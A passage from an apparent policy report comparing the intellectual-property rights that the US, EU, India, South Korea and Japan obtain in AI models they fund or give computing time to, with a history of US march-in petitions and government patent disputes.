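Standard terms may be coming. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, a set of Department of Energy slides from March 2026, lists drafting intellectual-property language for "lightweight agreements" between companies and laboratories as one task of the department's AI models consortium. Energy Secretary Chris Wright prefers speed to a long process, and told an audience in May that the department simply looks for "a business deal that works for industry and government". That approach gets machines running sooner, but it makes it easy to put off deciding who owns the models.

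### Private data centres on federal land

The government can also support AI by leasing land to a company that builds its own data centre. A lease resembles a funding agreement even less than a compute allocation does, because the government supplies neither money nor computing. The Energy Department's older title statutes probably don't apply to an ordinary lease either, although they might if the lease also set up joint research with a laboratory.

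The government can still put conditions in the lease. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites for large AI data centres. Developers would have to pay all construction and operating costs, supply enough clean power to match their needs, and meet security standards. They would have to work with the government's AI Safety Institute to assess the national-security implications of models developed there. This last condition would have let officials test a model but would not have given the government ownership of the model or a general licence to use it.

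President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and replaced it with one on faster permits. Argonne announced Solstice under the new order, which still offers federal land for data centres but does not include the testing condition. An agency could negotiate a similar condition in an individual lease, or ask for a share of the computing time, as Oak Ridge did with Lux. It would have the strongest bargaining position at a site that already had a power connection, since developers may wait years for one elsewhere.

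### One model, four kinds of support

Suppose a company uses 60 million of its own GPU-hours to train a general-purpose base model. At $2 per GPU-hour, this costs $120 million. At the chip speed assumed earlier, it comes to about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, a little under Anthropic's 10^26 ceiling. The company then uses 1.2 million public GPU-hours, worth $2.4 million, to retrain the model for materials science. The public has supplied about 2% of the total computing.

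| How the public time arrives | Government's rights in the scientific version | Government's rights in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Free licence to new inventions, and a right to obtain and use the weights if they are data | Probably none |
| Defence contract that pays for the time | Unlimited rights if public money paid for all the retraining, or government-purpose rights if the company shared the cost | Restricted rights if it is separate non-commercial software, but possibly government-purpose rights if it is not separable |
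| Other transaction | Whatever the parties agree | Whatever the parties agree |
| Bare allocation, full-cost or industrial terms | No general licence | None |
| Bare allocation, open-research terms | Free licence to new inventions, and unlimited rights in technical data | Possibly unlimited rights, if the weights are technical data "specifically used" in the work |

With a grant, the company can't protect the scientific version from government rights by adding its own money. If it used another million private GPU-hours on the retraining, any invention from the project would still be a subject invention, even if the company accounted for the public and private funding separately. A large company would usually keep title to an invention made under a Department of Energy science award, because the department's *Class Waiver of Patent Rights to Inventions* (2022) gives up the government's claim.

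The government is less likely to have rights in the base model because the company trained it in a separate private project. Under the Bayh-Dole regulations, the government gets no rights in inventions from a closely related private project if that project falls outside the planned work of the funded one and does not interfere with it. The two projects can run at the same time and share new knowledge, so the company could use what it learned from the materials project in its next commercial model without giving the government rights in every later invention.

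The company could still lose some control over a method it devised for the base model. Suppose its engineers thought of a cheaper way to train on long documents but first got it to work during the 1.2 million public hours. The company would have first reduced the method to practice under the grant, so the government would get a free licence to any patent on it. A small grant could therefore give the government rights in a technique that the company might use in every model it sells, though not in the base model's weights.

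Under a defence contract, the government's rights may depend on whether it pays for computing or lends a computer. If the company rents the 1.2 million hours and charges the Navy $2.4 million, public money has clearly paid for development. If the Navy instead lets the company use a military supercomputer for free, there is no computing cost to charge, and a company that also paid its own engineers could argue that it developed the scientific version at private expense. The Navy would object that it had supplied the same help in another form. A contract that provides machine time should state how the parties will count it.

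Under an other transaction, the parties can set different rights for the two models, but the agreement should name the base model.

The government's rights vary most when a company receives only an allocation of computing time. The same 1.2 million hours could give the government nothing under an ALCC industrial award, or a claim to the $120 million base model under an open-research agreement. The type of agreement the company chooses may therefore matter more than the value of the help it receives.

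### Separating public and private weights

Defence officials judge who paid for each separable part of a program. If a company writes 99 subroutines with its own money and one with the Navy's, the Navy should get unlimited rights only in that one. Without this rule, a small public contribution could make a whole private program count as jointly funded.

The rule works well for a model with an adapter. One table of weights in the base model might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. A common kind of adapter leaves that table unchanged and stores two smaller ones, one with 8,192 rows and 16 columns and the other with 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Multiplying them gives a full-sized table of changes to add to the original. The adapter has about 262,000 numbers, 0.4% as many as the original table, and the company can keep it in a separate file. If the Navy paid for the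 adapter, it could have unlimited rights in that file and restricted rights in the base model.

Developers often merge the file of changes into the file of original weights because a merged model is simpler and slightly faster to run. Merging adds each change to the original weight and saves the total. If a weight was 0.4120 and the public work added 0.0030, the merged file contains only 0.4150. Every weight in the merged file may therefore reflect both private and public work.

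The company can argue that the parts are still separable, since subtracting the base model recovers the changes. The Navy can reply that the defence rules' example of a separable part is a subroutine that performs a specific function. The changes do nothing by themselves, so the smallest part that performs a function may be the entire model. The Navy would then have helped pay for the entire model and could claim government-purpose rights in all of it, including the base model. The definition of mixed funding has no minimum share, so a 2% contribution could be enough.

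The company has the better argument if it trained an adapter and merged it later, since it can produce the two original files and show who paid for each. Its case is weaker if it retrained all the weights together, because the changes never existed as a separate component. A judge might still hesitate to give the Navy wide rights in a $120 million model in return for $2.4 million, but the company would be relying on the judge's sense of proportion rather than on clear wording.

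Subtraction also creates a security problem, because anyone with both the merged file and the adapter can work out the base model almost exactly. If the Navy published both, it would in effect publish the company's private weights. A company that wants to protect its base model should deliver the adapter separately and put the restrictive legend on any merged copy. It should also start its next commercial model from the untouched base, so nobody can later claim that the new model contains the public work.

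GPU-hours could help the parties agree on more proportionate terms, because computers record them automatically and an auditor can check them. They measure cost better than value, since the last 2% of the computing may supply most of a model's skill in materials science, but they are a reasonable guide to who paid for the base model. A contract could provide, for example, that if public computing makes up less than 5% of the total, the government gets only the rights in the base model that it needs to run the scientific version.

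## What other governments ask for in return for money and compute

Governments outside the United States also tend to let developers keep publicly supported models, but they ask for different things in return. The European Union can reserve a say in sales to foreign buyers, India has taken a claim on a developer's shares, and South Korea gives more money to companies that publish their models' weights.

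The EU publishes its full standard grant agreement. For India and South Korea, the evidence comes from official announcements and press reports, which are less precise than a signed contract. This comparison leaves out the United Kingdom because it did not examine the terms of the AI Research Resource or the Sovereign AI unit there.

### Horizon Europe grants

Grants from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, follow a model grant agreement that the European Commission (2026) last updated on 1 June. Suppose a Dutch university and a Belgian start-up use an €8 million grant to train a model that reads medical scans. The two partners own the model, jointly if they built it together and nobody can separate their contributions, which is likely for a single set of weights. Unless they agree otherwise, either joint owner may license it to others non-exclusively after giving the other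 45 days' notice and fair compensation.

The agreement's rights apply to "results", and it lists models as research outputs alongside data, software and algorithms. The partners and the Commission therefore do not need to argue about whether weights are data or software, as the parties to an American defence contract might.

The EU's own licence is narrow. Its institutions and agencies may use the results free of charge to develop, carry out and monitor EU policies, but not commercially or in competition with the owners. The European Medicines Agency could use the scan model to study the effects of a screening policy, but a Dutch public hospital could not demand it for diagnosing patients. National authorities get access only to results from civil-security research, and only under a separate agreement with confidentiality terms. Access rights normally exclude sub-licensing, so an EU agency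 would need the owners' consent to pass the model to a contractor, whereas the US government's free patent licence covers contractors automatically.

The licence does not cover "background", meaning what the partners brought to the project. If the start-up had fine-tuned its own base model, the EU would have rights in the new weights but not in the base. It is also unclear whether the EU would get a copy of anything, because the agreement defines access rights as rights "to use" results, and the start-up could argue that an account on its servers is enough. The Commission can avoid this problem by adding wider access rights to the conditions of a particular funding call.

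Public buyers get better terms when an EU grant helps them procure new technology. The contractor normally keeps the intellectual property, but the buyers may use the results free of charge for their own purposes and have other companies exploit the results for them on fair and reasonable terms. A group of hospitals that bought the scan model this way could hire a rival of the start-up to maintain it, if they had the weights.

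### Publication, neglect and emergencies

Grant recipients must share their results "as soon as feasible", subject to intellectual property protection, security rules and legitimate interests. They must make their scientific papers open to everyone immediately. Research data must be as open as possible and as closed as necessary, and a team that withholds data must explain why in its data management plan. A start-up that intended to sell the scan model could cite its commercial interests and keep the weights secret.

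The partners must also make their best efforts to put the model to use for up to four years after the project. If nobody is using it after one year, the remedy is much milder than march-in. The partners normally have to advertise the model on the Horizon Results Platform, where the EU lists results for potential users.

The EU can demand more in a public emergency if the original call provided for it. The funding body may require the partners to license the model, on fair terms, to organisations that need it to deal with the emergency. It may also require them to put any research output, including models, in a public repository immediately under an open licence. Partners can offer licences instead if publishing would harm their legitimate interests. Both powers expire four years after the project ends.

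### Sales outside the EU

The agreement's most distinctive power lets the funding body object to deals with foreign buyers. For example, an American company might offer the partners €40 million for an exclusive licence to the scan model. If the call included a right to object, the partners would first have to notify the funding body, describe the buyer's plans and assess the effect on Europe's competitiveness and security. The funding body would have 60 days to object or attach conditions, and the partners could not complete the deal in the meantime. The funding body keeps this power for four years after the project, which is probably longer than most models remain commercially useful.

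This power covers only transfers of ownership and exclusive licences to organisations in countries not associated with Horizon Europe. The partners could still sell the American company a non-exclusive licence or publish the weights for anyone to download. In nuclear research funded through Euratom, the EU's atomic energy programme, the power also covers non-exclusive licences.

Stricter rules apply when a call restricts participation or foreign control for strategic or security reasons. The partners then need approval before granting any licence to an organisation in an ineligible country, and in some cases to one controlled from such a country. This rule has no stated end date. It also has no exception for free public licences, whereas the Genesis template in the United States exempts them, so publishing the weights worldwide could require approval.

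If a funding call restricts control for strategic reasons, it also limits what a team can build on. Unless the funding body agrees, the partners may not use background material that would let an ineligible country, or an entity from one, restrict how they exploit their results. A team that wanted to fine-tune an American company's open weights would have to check the licence first. If the licence banned certain commercial uses, the team might have to choose another base model or train its own.

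The agreement's remedies for breach include rejecting costs, reducing the grant, suspending payments and terminating the project. These work best while the EU still owes the partners money. If the partners sent the weights to a forbidden buyer three years after the final payment, the Commission might recover some of the grant, but it could not recall the copy. The intellectual-property rules give the EU no royalty or shares, and no equivalent of the US government's power to take title to an invention.

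### European computing time

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which manages Europe's shared supercomputers, asks for less. It supports 19 AI Factories, centres that offer companies and researchers computing time and technical help, in 16 countries. It says access through its calls is free. Users generally agree to acknowledge the help in their publications, take part in events that publicise the results and file a final report. None of this gives the EU a claim on the weights, although each call can add its own conditions.

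Small AI companies and start-ups can use LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, for free, while other industrial users can pay for what they use. A start-up that asks for up to 50,000 GPU-hours can get approval within four working days. At two dollars an hour, 50,000 GPU-hours would be worth $100,000, which is enough to adapt an existing model but far too little to train a large one. Larger requests take longer to process and have fixed deadlines.

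EuroHPC is also seeking bids for AI gigafactories, which are much larger centres. EuroHPC JU lists the consortium's eligibility and its "Sovereignty & Autonomy" among the tender conditions. These conditions concern who may build and run a gigafactory, so a company might meet all of them and still need another agreement to settle its customers' rights over models trained there.

### The IndiaAI Mission

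India has combined a public-use licence with a financial claim. The IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion), invited proposals for Indian foundation models in January 2025. The developer keeps the intellectual property and gives the government a perpetual licence for public use, according to domain-b's *India gets into AI mode, plans to build own LLM*. Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission* reported that Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the electronics ministry, said companies could make money from their models but the government would "retain full autonomy" to use them for the public good.

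This licence looks broader than the EU's. An Indian ministry could probably run a supported model in a telephone service for farmers, which goes well beyond monitoring policy. But "public use" could mean use by public bodies or use by the public. Under the second reading, the government could offer the model free to every citizen, in competition with the developer's own product. The reported wording also leaves open whether the government receives the weights and whether the licence covers later versions.

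A company can apply with a model it has already started, according to the call's text as reproduced by Janmabhumi, so it might have paid for most of the training before receiving government help. American defence rules would take that private money into account. The reported Indian clause refers simply to the model, so a modest subsidy could give the government a permanent licence to all of it.

*Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), a press release from India's electronics ministry (MeitY), describes grants and computing credits released as developers reach milestones, with equity investment "through mutual agreements". IndiaAI, the body that runs the mission, said direct funding would come first and equity-based funding later. The government can presumably withhold the next payment if a developer misses a milestone. The announcements mention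 no other penalty for breach and no limit on selling a model abroad.

The size of the subsidy has varied. In 2025 the ministry said the mission would bear up to 40% of eligible users' computing costs. The lowest price bidders offered for a single Nvidia H100 of the fastest type was 170 rupees an hour, so the subsidy at that price was up to about 80 US cents an hour. In February 2026 PIB, the government's press office, said the support for start-ups building models covered up to 25% of their computing costs, through a mix of grants and equity.

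By August 2026 the government had picked 20 model proposals for support and approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). If all those hours were on H100-class chips at the speed assumed earlier, the projects together would get about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of Anthropic's 10^26 ceiling.

### Sarvam's shares

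The Bengaluru start-up Sarvam received subsidised GPU time in return for issuing the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must convert into shares. The Free Press Journal reported that the debentures would probably convert into 1–2% of the company during a funding round that valued it at about $1.5 billion. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $15–30 million. An official said the mission's support had to produce some form of "value capture".

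Sarvam also agreed to open-source its models after public pressure, and co-founder Pratyush Kumar described the government's support as a compute-for-equity arrangement, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. Open-sourcing therefore seems to have been the company's decision rather than a condition of receiving the GPUs.

The government's stake also covers business unrelated to the supported model. In November 2026 Sarvam drew criticism for offering customers access to open-weight models from other developers, several of them Chinese. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that a company with preferential access to GPUs should be accountable for the technology it was supposed to develop, but they put more of the blame on government policy. The announced terms do not forbid this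 business, and the government, as a shareholder, would profit if it succeeded.

### Models that the Indian state owns

The Indian Navy has asked for far more than the IndiaAI Mission does. iDEX, the defence ministry's innovation programme, published a challenge to build a language model for naval work. All source code, training data, training pipelines and weights are to be the "exclusive intellectual property of the Indian Navy". The model must be able to run on computers with no outside connection. The winner must also train naval staff to fine-tune and redeploy the model without its help.

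These terms deal with several problems that American agencies often leave until later. The Navy would have the training data as well as the weights, and its staff would know how to produce the next version. But the winner could not resell the model, so it would need to earn its profit from the contract or from later naval work. The winner also could not give the Navy exclusive ownership if it started from someone else's open weights, because thousands of other people may use that base model.

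The IndiaAI Mission is to supply the computing time for the Navy's model, so the same public GPUs could produce both a model owned by a start-up and one owned by the state.

A minister also described BharatGen, a publicly backed family of models for Indian languages, to Parliament as the country's first "government-owned" sovereign language model, according to Daily Excelsior's *Dr Jitendra updates RS about Bharat GenAI*. That phrase indicates who has title to the model but does not establish who may copy it or sell services based on it.

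### South Korea's competition

South Korea relies more on competition than on licences. In June 2025 its science ministry invited companies to build foundation models that perform at least 95% as well as the latest global ones. It planned to support up to five teams with chips, data and money for recruiting researchers, and to reduce the number of teams every six months. Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works* reported that the government's share of the funding would depend on both the company's size and how open its model was.

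This lets a developer that expects to earn little from secret weights publish them and receive more support, while one with a valuable product can keep more of it closed and accept less. The ministry also gave credit for openness when it chose the first five teams that August. It praised their plans to let other companies use the models commercially, according to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. In December it said it would release the models in stages as open source.

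The companies appear to keep ownership, and the press reports mention no separate government licence. Applicants did have to submit plans for contributing to the country, for example by widening public access to AI, and the ministry intended to support the models' use in defence and security. If a team publishes its weights on terms that allow commercial use, a ministry can download them like anyone else. It would need a further agreement to use a closed model.

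The programme is unusually strict about where the weights come from. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud, part of one of the country's largest internet companies, because its model used existing open-source components to process video and sound. The Korea Times reported in *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) that the ministry required teams to train their models from newly initialised weights. The ministry wanted a model free of outside licensing constraints, but this rule also excluded components that imposed no such constraints.

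Training from scratch simplifies the rights in the finished model, because there is no foreign base model whose licence might change or restrict government use. But each team must repeat work that others have already published, with limited computing power. Each team that received GPU support initially got either 512 Nvidia B200 chips or 1,024 H100s. Running without interruption for six months at the speed assumed earlier, 1,024 H100s would perform about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, or a fifteenth of Anthropic's ceiling.

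### Elimination as a sanction

NC AI left the competition at the same time as Naver Cloud, and Motif Technologies joined later. In August 2026 the ministry narrowly eliminated Motif, even though it had done well on a prominent benchmark. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, experts' judgements for 35 and users' for 25, according to Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced to the final round, according to MLex's *LG AI, SK Telecom, Upstage advance to final round* (2026).

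A team can be eliminated for falling behind the others or failing an entry condition, even if it has not broken any promise. It then receives no further support, but the reports do not suggest that it must give its model to the state.

The six-monthly rounds still let the ministry change what it asks for, because it controls the next block of GPUs, whereas a licence is hard to widen once signed. *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) reports that the ministry calls the criteria a "moving target" and says it settled them in consultation with all four teams. The ministry was responding to complaints about Motif's elimination and demands for its detailed scores. A team that cannot predict the next criteria may be reluctant to invest its own money, so the ministry can change them only so often before companies lose interest.

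The rules may soon change more radically. Money Today (2026) reported that the ministry was considering a major restructuring because Korean models were still well behind the best foreign ones. If the government concentrates its chips on fewer companies, it will have good reason to ask each for more.

### What Japanese projects publish

Japan supports generative AI through its GENIAC programme. In one project, the company ABEJA is developing a model that can work through long documents and run on customers' own computers. According to a project summary published by Japan's research agency NEDO, ABEJA plans to publish the project's outputs, but not models trained on client companies' data. This division is sensible because the public gets the general tool and clients do not have to expose their records.

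In another project, the company Asilla is building models that interpret security-camera footage. According to NEDO, Asilla is starting from Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models from China's Alibaba, and will add the resulting models to its existing commercial product. South Korea's rule requiring newly initialised weights would have excluded this project. Japan gets a useful specialised model with much less computing than training from scratch would take, but the model depends on foreign weights.

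Japan also has a counterpart to the Bayh-Dole Act that lets the state request licences in the public interest. This comparison does not cover that law or GENIAC's contracts, so Japan is not in the table.

### The terms side by side

A dash means that an individual call or contract would have to settle the point.

| Term | Horizon Europe grant | EuroHPC computing time | IndiaAI Mission | Indian Navy challenge | South Korean competition |
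|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the model | Developer | — | Developer | Navy | Apparently the developer |
| State's licence | Free, for EU policy work only | — | Perpetual, for public use | Not needed | None reported |
| Duty to publish | Yes, but commercial interests can justify secrecy | Final report | None announced | — | No fixed duty reported, but more state money for openness |
| Limit on transfer abroad | Objection or prior approval, if the call provides for it | — | None announced | Navy decides, as owner | None reported |
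| Financial share | None | — | Equity, by agreement | — | None reported |
| Penalty | Less money, or termination | — | Withheld payments | — | Elimination, mainly for weak results |
| Power over deployment | Compulsory licences in an emergency, if the call provides for them | — | None announced | Full, as owner | None reported |

Developers most commonly keep ownership of their models, as they do in the United States. The EU and India also require developers to give the state a free licence for some public purpose. State ownership is rare, and the clearest case is a military model with few other customers. India is the only government in this group that takes equity in exchange for computing time.

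Few of these governments make sure they will receive the weights. The Navy does, by requiring everything needed to retrain the model. South Korea can get the weights indirectly, when a team publishes them. The EU and the IndiaAI Mission have rights to use a model that may remain on the developer's servers.

In the table, only the Navy has clearly reserved a power to stop a developer from running or releasing its own model. The EU comes closest with its power to block an exclusive licence to a foreign company, but the developer itself can still sell the model. The EU's emergency powers widen access to the model. None of the terms described here requires a model to pass a safety test before release, even in South Korea, where the ministry already tests the models every six months to decide who gets the chips.

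## How often governments have used these rights

India's and South Korea's AI programmes are too new to show whether officials will use the rights that grants and contracts give them over models. American agencies have worked under the Bayh-Dole Act since 1980, and they routinely use some of their rights in funded work but have never used others.

### The march-in petitions

No agency has ever used its march-in rights. In its February 2026 report, GAO counted about a dozen petitions since 1980, mostly about the price of drugs or other medical technology. Agencies refused them all, so no court has had to decide what the Act's march-in tests mean. The agencies' reasons for refusing only partly support the claim that the state already has strong rights and officials are too timid to use them.

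The first petition came in March 1997 from CellPro, which sold a device for separating stem cells. Johns Hopkins University was suing the company for patent infringement. Birch Bayh, the former senator whose name is on the Act, was one of the two people who filed the petition, according to KEI's *Timeline regard Bayh-Dole march-in right requests*. CellPro argued that Hopkins had failed to bring the invention to market. JD Supra's *March-In Rights and Compulsory License* reports that the NIH found Hopkins was making reasonable efforts to do so, even if it was slower than CellPro. By that reasoning, a start-up slowly preparing a product based on the NSF-funded chemistry method would probably be safe from march-in.

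Abbott raised the US price of its HIV drug Norvir about fivefold in 2003, and a consumer group and members of Congress asked the NIH to use its march-in rights. The agency refused because Abbott had made the drug available. It thought Congress should deal with prices, according to Pink Sheet's *Norvir Exclusivity Is Safe; NIH Says "March-In" Test Is Availability, Not Price*.

The longest dispute was over Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug from federally funded research at the University of California. In January 2016, KEI and a patients' group asked the NIH and the Defense Department to authorise generic versions, as KEI's *Xtandi (INN enzalutamide) Timeline* records. The drug then cost more than $129,000 a year, according to *The Catch-22 of Bayh-Dole March-In Rights* (Sachs, 2016). The NIH refused that June without a hearing. Pink Sheet's *Reining In “March In”* reported that the agency saw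 march-in as a remedy for shortages, not high prices.

Patients tried again in 2021, arguing that a drug sold for far more in the United States than abroad was not "available to the public on reasonable terms", as the Act's definition of practical application requires. One supporter told GAO that Xtandi cost some Americans around $190,000 in 2022, against $30,000 to $57,000 in other rich countries. The NIH refused again in March 2023, finding that the drug was widely available and had treated 200,000 patients over a decade, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges. Goodwin's *NIH Again Refuses to Exercise March-In Rights to Control Drug Price* (2023) notes that the agency followed its earlier decisions in treating use and availability as enough.

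The Act's wording favours the petitioners on this point. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *How Soon Could President Biden Enable Generic Competition to Xtandi* (2023), they also complained that the agency had ignored its parent department's 2021 promise to give such petitions "due consideration". A future administration could adopt the petitioners' reading of the Act without a change in the law.

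It would find the NIH's second reason harder to overcome. The agency doubted that march-in would lower the price, because the proceedings are slow and the patents did not have long to run. The last of the three patents was due to expire in August 2027, more than four years after the decision. If four years is too short for march-in to be useful, march-in has little chance of opening up an AI model that its developer will replace within a year.

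The NIH's earlier refusal over Fabrazyme is an even closer parallel with AI. In 2010 patients with a rare inherited disease asked the NIH to license other manufacturers because the drug's maker could not produce enough. The NIH refused despite the shortage, partly because a new manufacturer would have needed years of testing and regulatory approval before supplying anyone. A company that received a march-in licence to the chemistry method would face a similar delay while it trained its own model.

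### The 2023 draft guidance on price

Officials have tried twice to settle whether price can justify march-in. In January 2021, at the end of President Trump's first term, NIST proposed a rule that would have barred agencies from marching in on price alone. The Biden administration dropped that provision. In December 2023 it published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding the Draft Interagency Guidance Framework* (2023), draft guidance that would let agencies consider price under two of the four march-in tests, those for practical application and for health or safety.

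The draft was more cautious than its reputation suggests. Agencies would have been free to ignore it, and it did not define an unreasonable price. GAO points out that only two of the draft's eight hypothetical cases discussed price, one about water purification and one about respiratory masks. None of the three cases about drug development treated price as a reason to march in.

In the draft, NIST proposed that the Act's term "products" could include a service that requires the use of the funded invention. Under that reading, an agency could examine what the start-up charges for access to its chemistry model, even though the start-up never sells copies of it.

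About 91% of the 51,762 public comments that took a side supported the draft. That figure is weak evidence of informed opinion, because 98% of the comments copied one of nine templates. A single template calling for cheaper drugs accounted for 42,587. Among the 1,022 comments that people wrote themselves, 64% supported the draft.

All 52 universities that commented opposed NIST's draft. Many feared that companies would stop licensing university inventions if an agency might later object to the price. A group of scholars, former judges and former officials thought the draft contradicted the text and purpose of the Bayh-Dole Act and wanted NIST to withdraw it, according to C-IP2's *Comment by 22 Scholars and Former Officials on Bayh Dole Guidance Framework* (2024).

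NIST revised the draft in August 2024 but never finished it, so agencies still have no agreed view on whether price counts. In December 2025, NIST officials told GAO that they had no timeline for finishing it because agencies and outside groups disagreed and the new administration had different priorities. Some officials at the agencies that helped write the draft had opposed using price from the start. In March 2025, the Bayh-Dole Coalition asked President Trump to reverse the policy, but as of that October the administration had not withdrawn the draft, Zhang reported.

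### The threat to Harvard's patents

The government came closest to using these powers in a dispute that had little to do with drug prices. On 8 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard's president that the department was starting to license the university's patents to others, and would take title where Harvard had missed its deadlines. IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* lists his three allegations:

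- Harvard had failed to disclose inventions, or to claim title to them, on time.
- It had not followed the Act's preference for American manufacturing.
- It had not taken effective steps to put its inventions to practical use.

Lutnick gave Harvard until 5 September to list every patent that came from federal grants and to prove that it had complied with the Act. He also asked how companies were using the patents and who held the licences, CBS News reported. Harvard held more than 5,800 patents in July 2024, according to The Standard's *Harvard patents targeted by Trump administration*, although not all of them came from federal money. A Harvard spokesperson called the letter "yet another retaliatory effort" and said the university was committed to complying. The administration was already trying to cut off Harvard's research grants in a wider dispute over antisemitism on campus.

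The letter had serious legal weaknesses. Only the agency that funded an invention can march in on it, so Commerce could act on inventions from its own grants but not on Harvard's whole portfolio. The NIH, which is not part of the Commerce Department, funds much of the university's medical research. The Act also requires an agency to make its case invention by invention, and the letter did not identify any that had been neglected. Lisa Ouellette, a law professor at Stanford, told Higher Ed Dive that there was "no articulation of any legal theory". Justin Mendoza, who campaigns for the use of march-in to lower drug prices, also thought the letter too vague and called the move an apparent abuse of the Act.

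The accusation about missed deadlines was potentially the most dangerous for Harvard. An agency that takes title for late paperwork does not have to show that an invention is unused or overpriced, and it avoids the march-in procedure and the wait for appeals, which the law firm WSGR described to clients. A university with thousands of patents has probably made some mistakes, so an official who wanted to take a patent might well find grounds to do so.

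Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited*, a law firm newsletter, suggested the letter might be more symbolic than substantive, partly because it asked for information universities already report. That seems right so far, since by early December 2026 there was no public sign that the department had licensed any Harvard patent or taken title to one. Lutnick had also said he would write to the University of California, where the Xtandi research took place.

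The dispute over Harvard's grants is a separate, ongoing case. A lower court ruled for the university, and in October 2026 the government asked an appeals court to let its funding cuts stand, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). The appeals judges seemed to doubt the government's argument that Harvard had sued in the wrong court, Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court* reported.

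### Would the government have to pay compensation?

If the Commerce Department did act, Harvard could argue that it was owed money under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, by the law firm MBHB, sets out both sides. The Supreme Court has never clearly decided whether this protection covers patents.

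Harvard's claim would be simplest if the government took title to the patent, because the university would lose all economic use of it. If the government only forced Harvard to license the patent to others, Harvard would keep the patent and some of its income. A court would then apply the three-part test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) and consider how much value Harvard had lost, whether the government had upset expectations on which Harvard had reasonably invested, and whether the action was part of a general public programme or aimed at Harvard alone.

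MBHB thinks all three parts favour Harvard. The university had more than 900 technology licences with over 650 companies, and forced licences to their competitors could make those deals less valuable. No agency had marched in for 45 years, so Harvard could argue that it had reasonably expected the power to stay unused. The government had also singled out one university during a political quarrel.

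The government's best reply is that Harvard agreed to these conditions when it took the money, and in an ordinary case the government would probably win on that point. The terms were in the statute before Harvard did the research, and a company that gets a march-in licence normally pays a royalty. It would also be odd if the government had to pay more for using a right because it had waited. Harvard's complaint about being singled out is stronger, but an agency could avoid it by applying the same rules to every university.

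The same reasoning applies to AI developers who hand over secret weights. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court rejected the company's claim for data it had submitted knowing the government might disclose them. A developer that delivers weights under a clause allowing publication would therefore have a weak claim if the government published them.

### Publishing funded research

Agencies have had far more success with the federal-purpose licence, which has helped make a large body of scientific writing free to read. In 2022 the White House told agencies to make articles from funded research free as soon as journals publish them, and the NIH has required this since July 2025. Its researchers deposit their accepted manuscripts in PubMed Central, the agency's online archive, and the NIH relies on its licence to post them.

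The arrangement works because the parties settle the rights before an article exists. Authors Alliance gives the example of the University of Michigan, which lets its academics own the copyright in their articles but keeps enough rights to comply with the federal licence. The NIH does not have to show that a particular journal charges too much or that an author has neglected the work.

An agency could do something similar for models by requiring every grantee to deposit its final weights in a public archive. But scientists already want people to read their articles, and the publisher bears most of the cost of free access. If a model is commercially valuable, that cost would fall on the university or its start-up, which would then have a strong reason to argue that the licence does not cover weights. The rule would be easiest to apply to academic models that nobody plans to sell.

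### Buying from someone else

The government also regularly uses other people's patents under section 1498 when it buys things. In 2023 the Justice Department invoked the section in a dispute over Moderna's Covid vaccine, telling a federal court that patent owners should sue the government over doses that Moderna had supplied under a federal contract. Payment can take a long time. Hughes Aircraft sued in 1973 over the government's use of its method for controlling satellites, and won more than $100 million two decades later.

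The free licence under the Bayh-Dole Act can remove even that cost, as it did for the Alzheimer's mice in the University of South Florida case. But the licence "does not provide rights or access to a licensee's final product", according to a statement in KEI's *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights*.

Government-purpose rights let an agency that holds a product's technical data buy more of the product from a competitor. The Army did this with the M4 carbine, although under a negotiated licence rather than the standard clause. Colt was the only supplier until a restriction on the Army's use of the rifle's technical data ended in 2009. In 2013 the Army awarded a rival, FN, a contract for up to 120,000 rifles for about $77 million, or roughly $640 each.

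The case also shows why developers worry about such rights. Colt filed for bankruptcy in 2015, partly because it had lost the Army's business. An AI company whose main customer was the Navy could suffer similarly if the Navy gave the company's weights to a cheaper contractor.

Agencies often fail to get what they need to use these rights. The Defense Department did not buy much of the technical data for the F-35 fighter, so it has struggled to take over maintenance from the manufacturers.

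### United States v. Gilead

Sometimes the government owns the patent itself and can sue a company that infringes it. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tested whether HIV drugs supplied by Gilead could also prevent infection, and the government patented this method of prevention. Gilead later earned billions of dollars from Truvada and Descovy, which people take to prevent HIV. In 2019 the government sued Gilead for infringement and sought more than $1 billion.

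In May 2023 a Delaware jury found that Gilead had not infringed the government's patents and that the patents were invalid. In a separate case, another court had already found that the government broke its research agreements with Gilead, partly by failing to tell the company promptly about the inventions. The two sides settled in January 2025, and Gilead received a licence to the government's patents.

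The suit shows that the government will sometimes take a large company to court over publicly funded work, even when it needs the company's products. It also shows that owning a patent does not guarantee payment. An agency that owned a patent on a training method might also go unpaid, and it would have a harder time proving infringement because an AI company can keep its training methods secret, while Gilead's drugs and their instructions were public.

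### Unused powers as leverage

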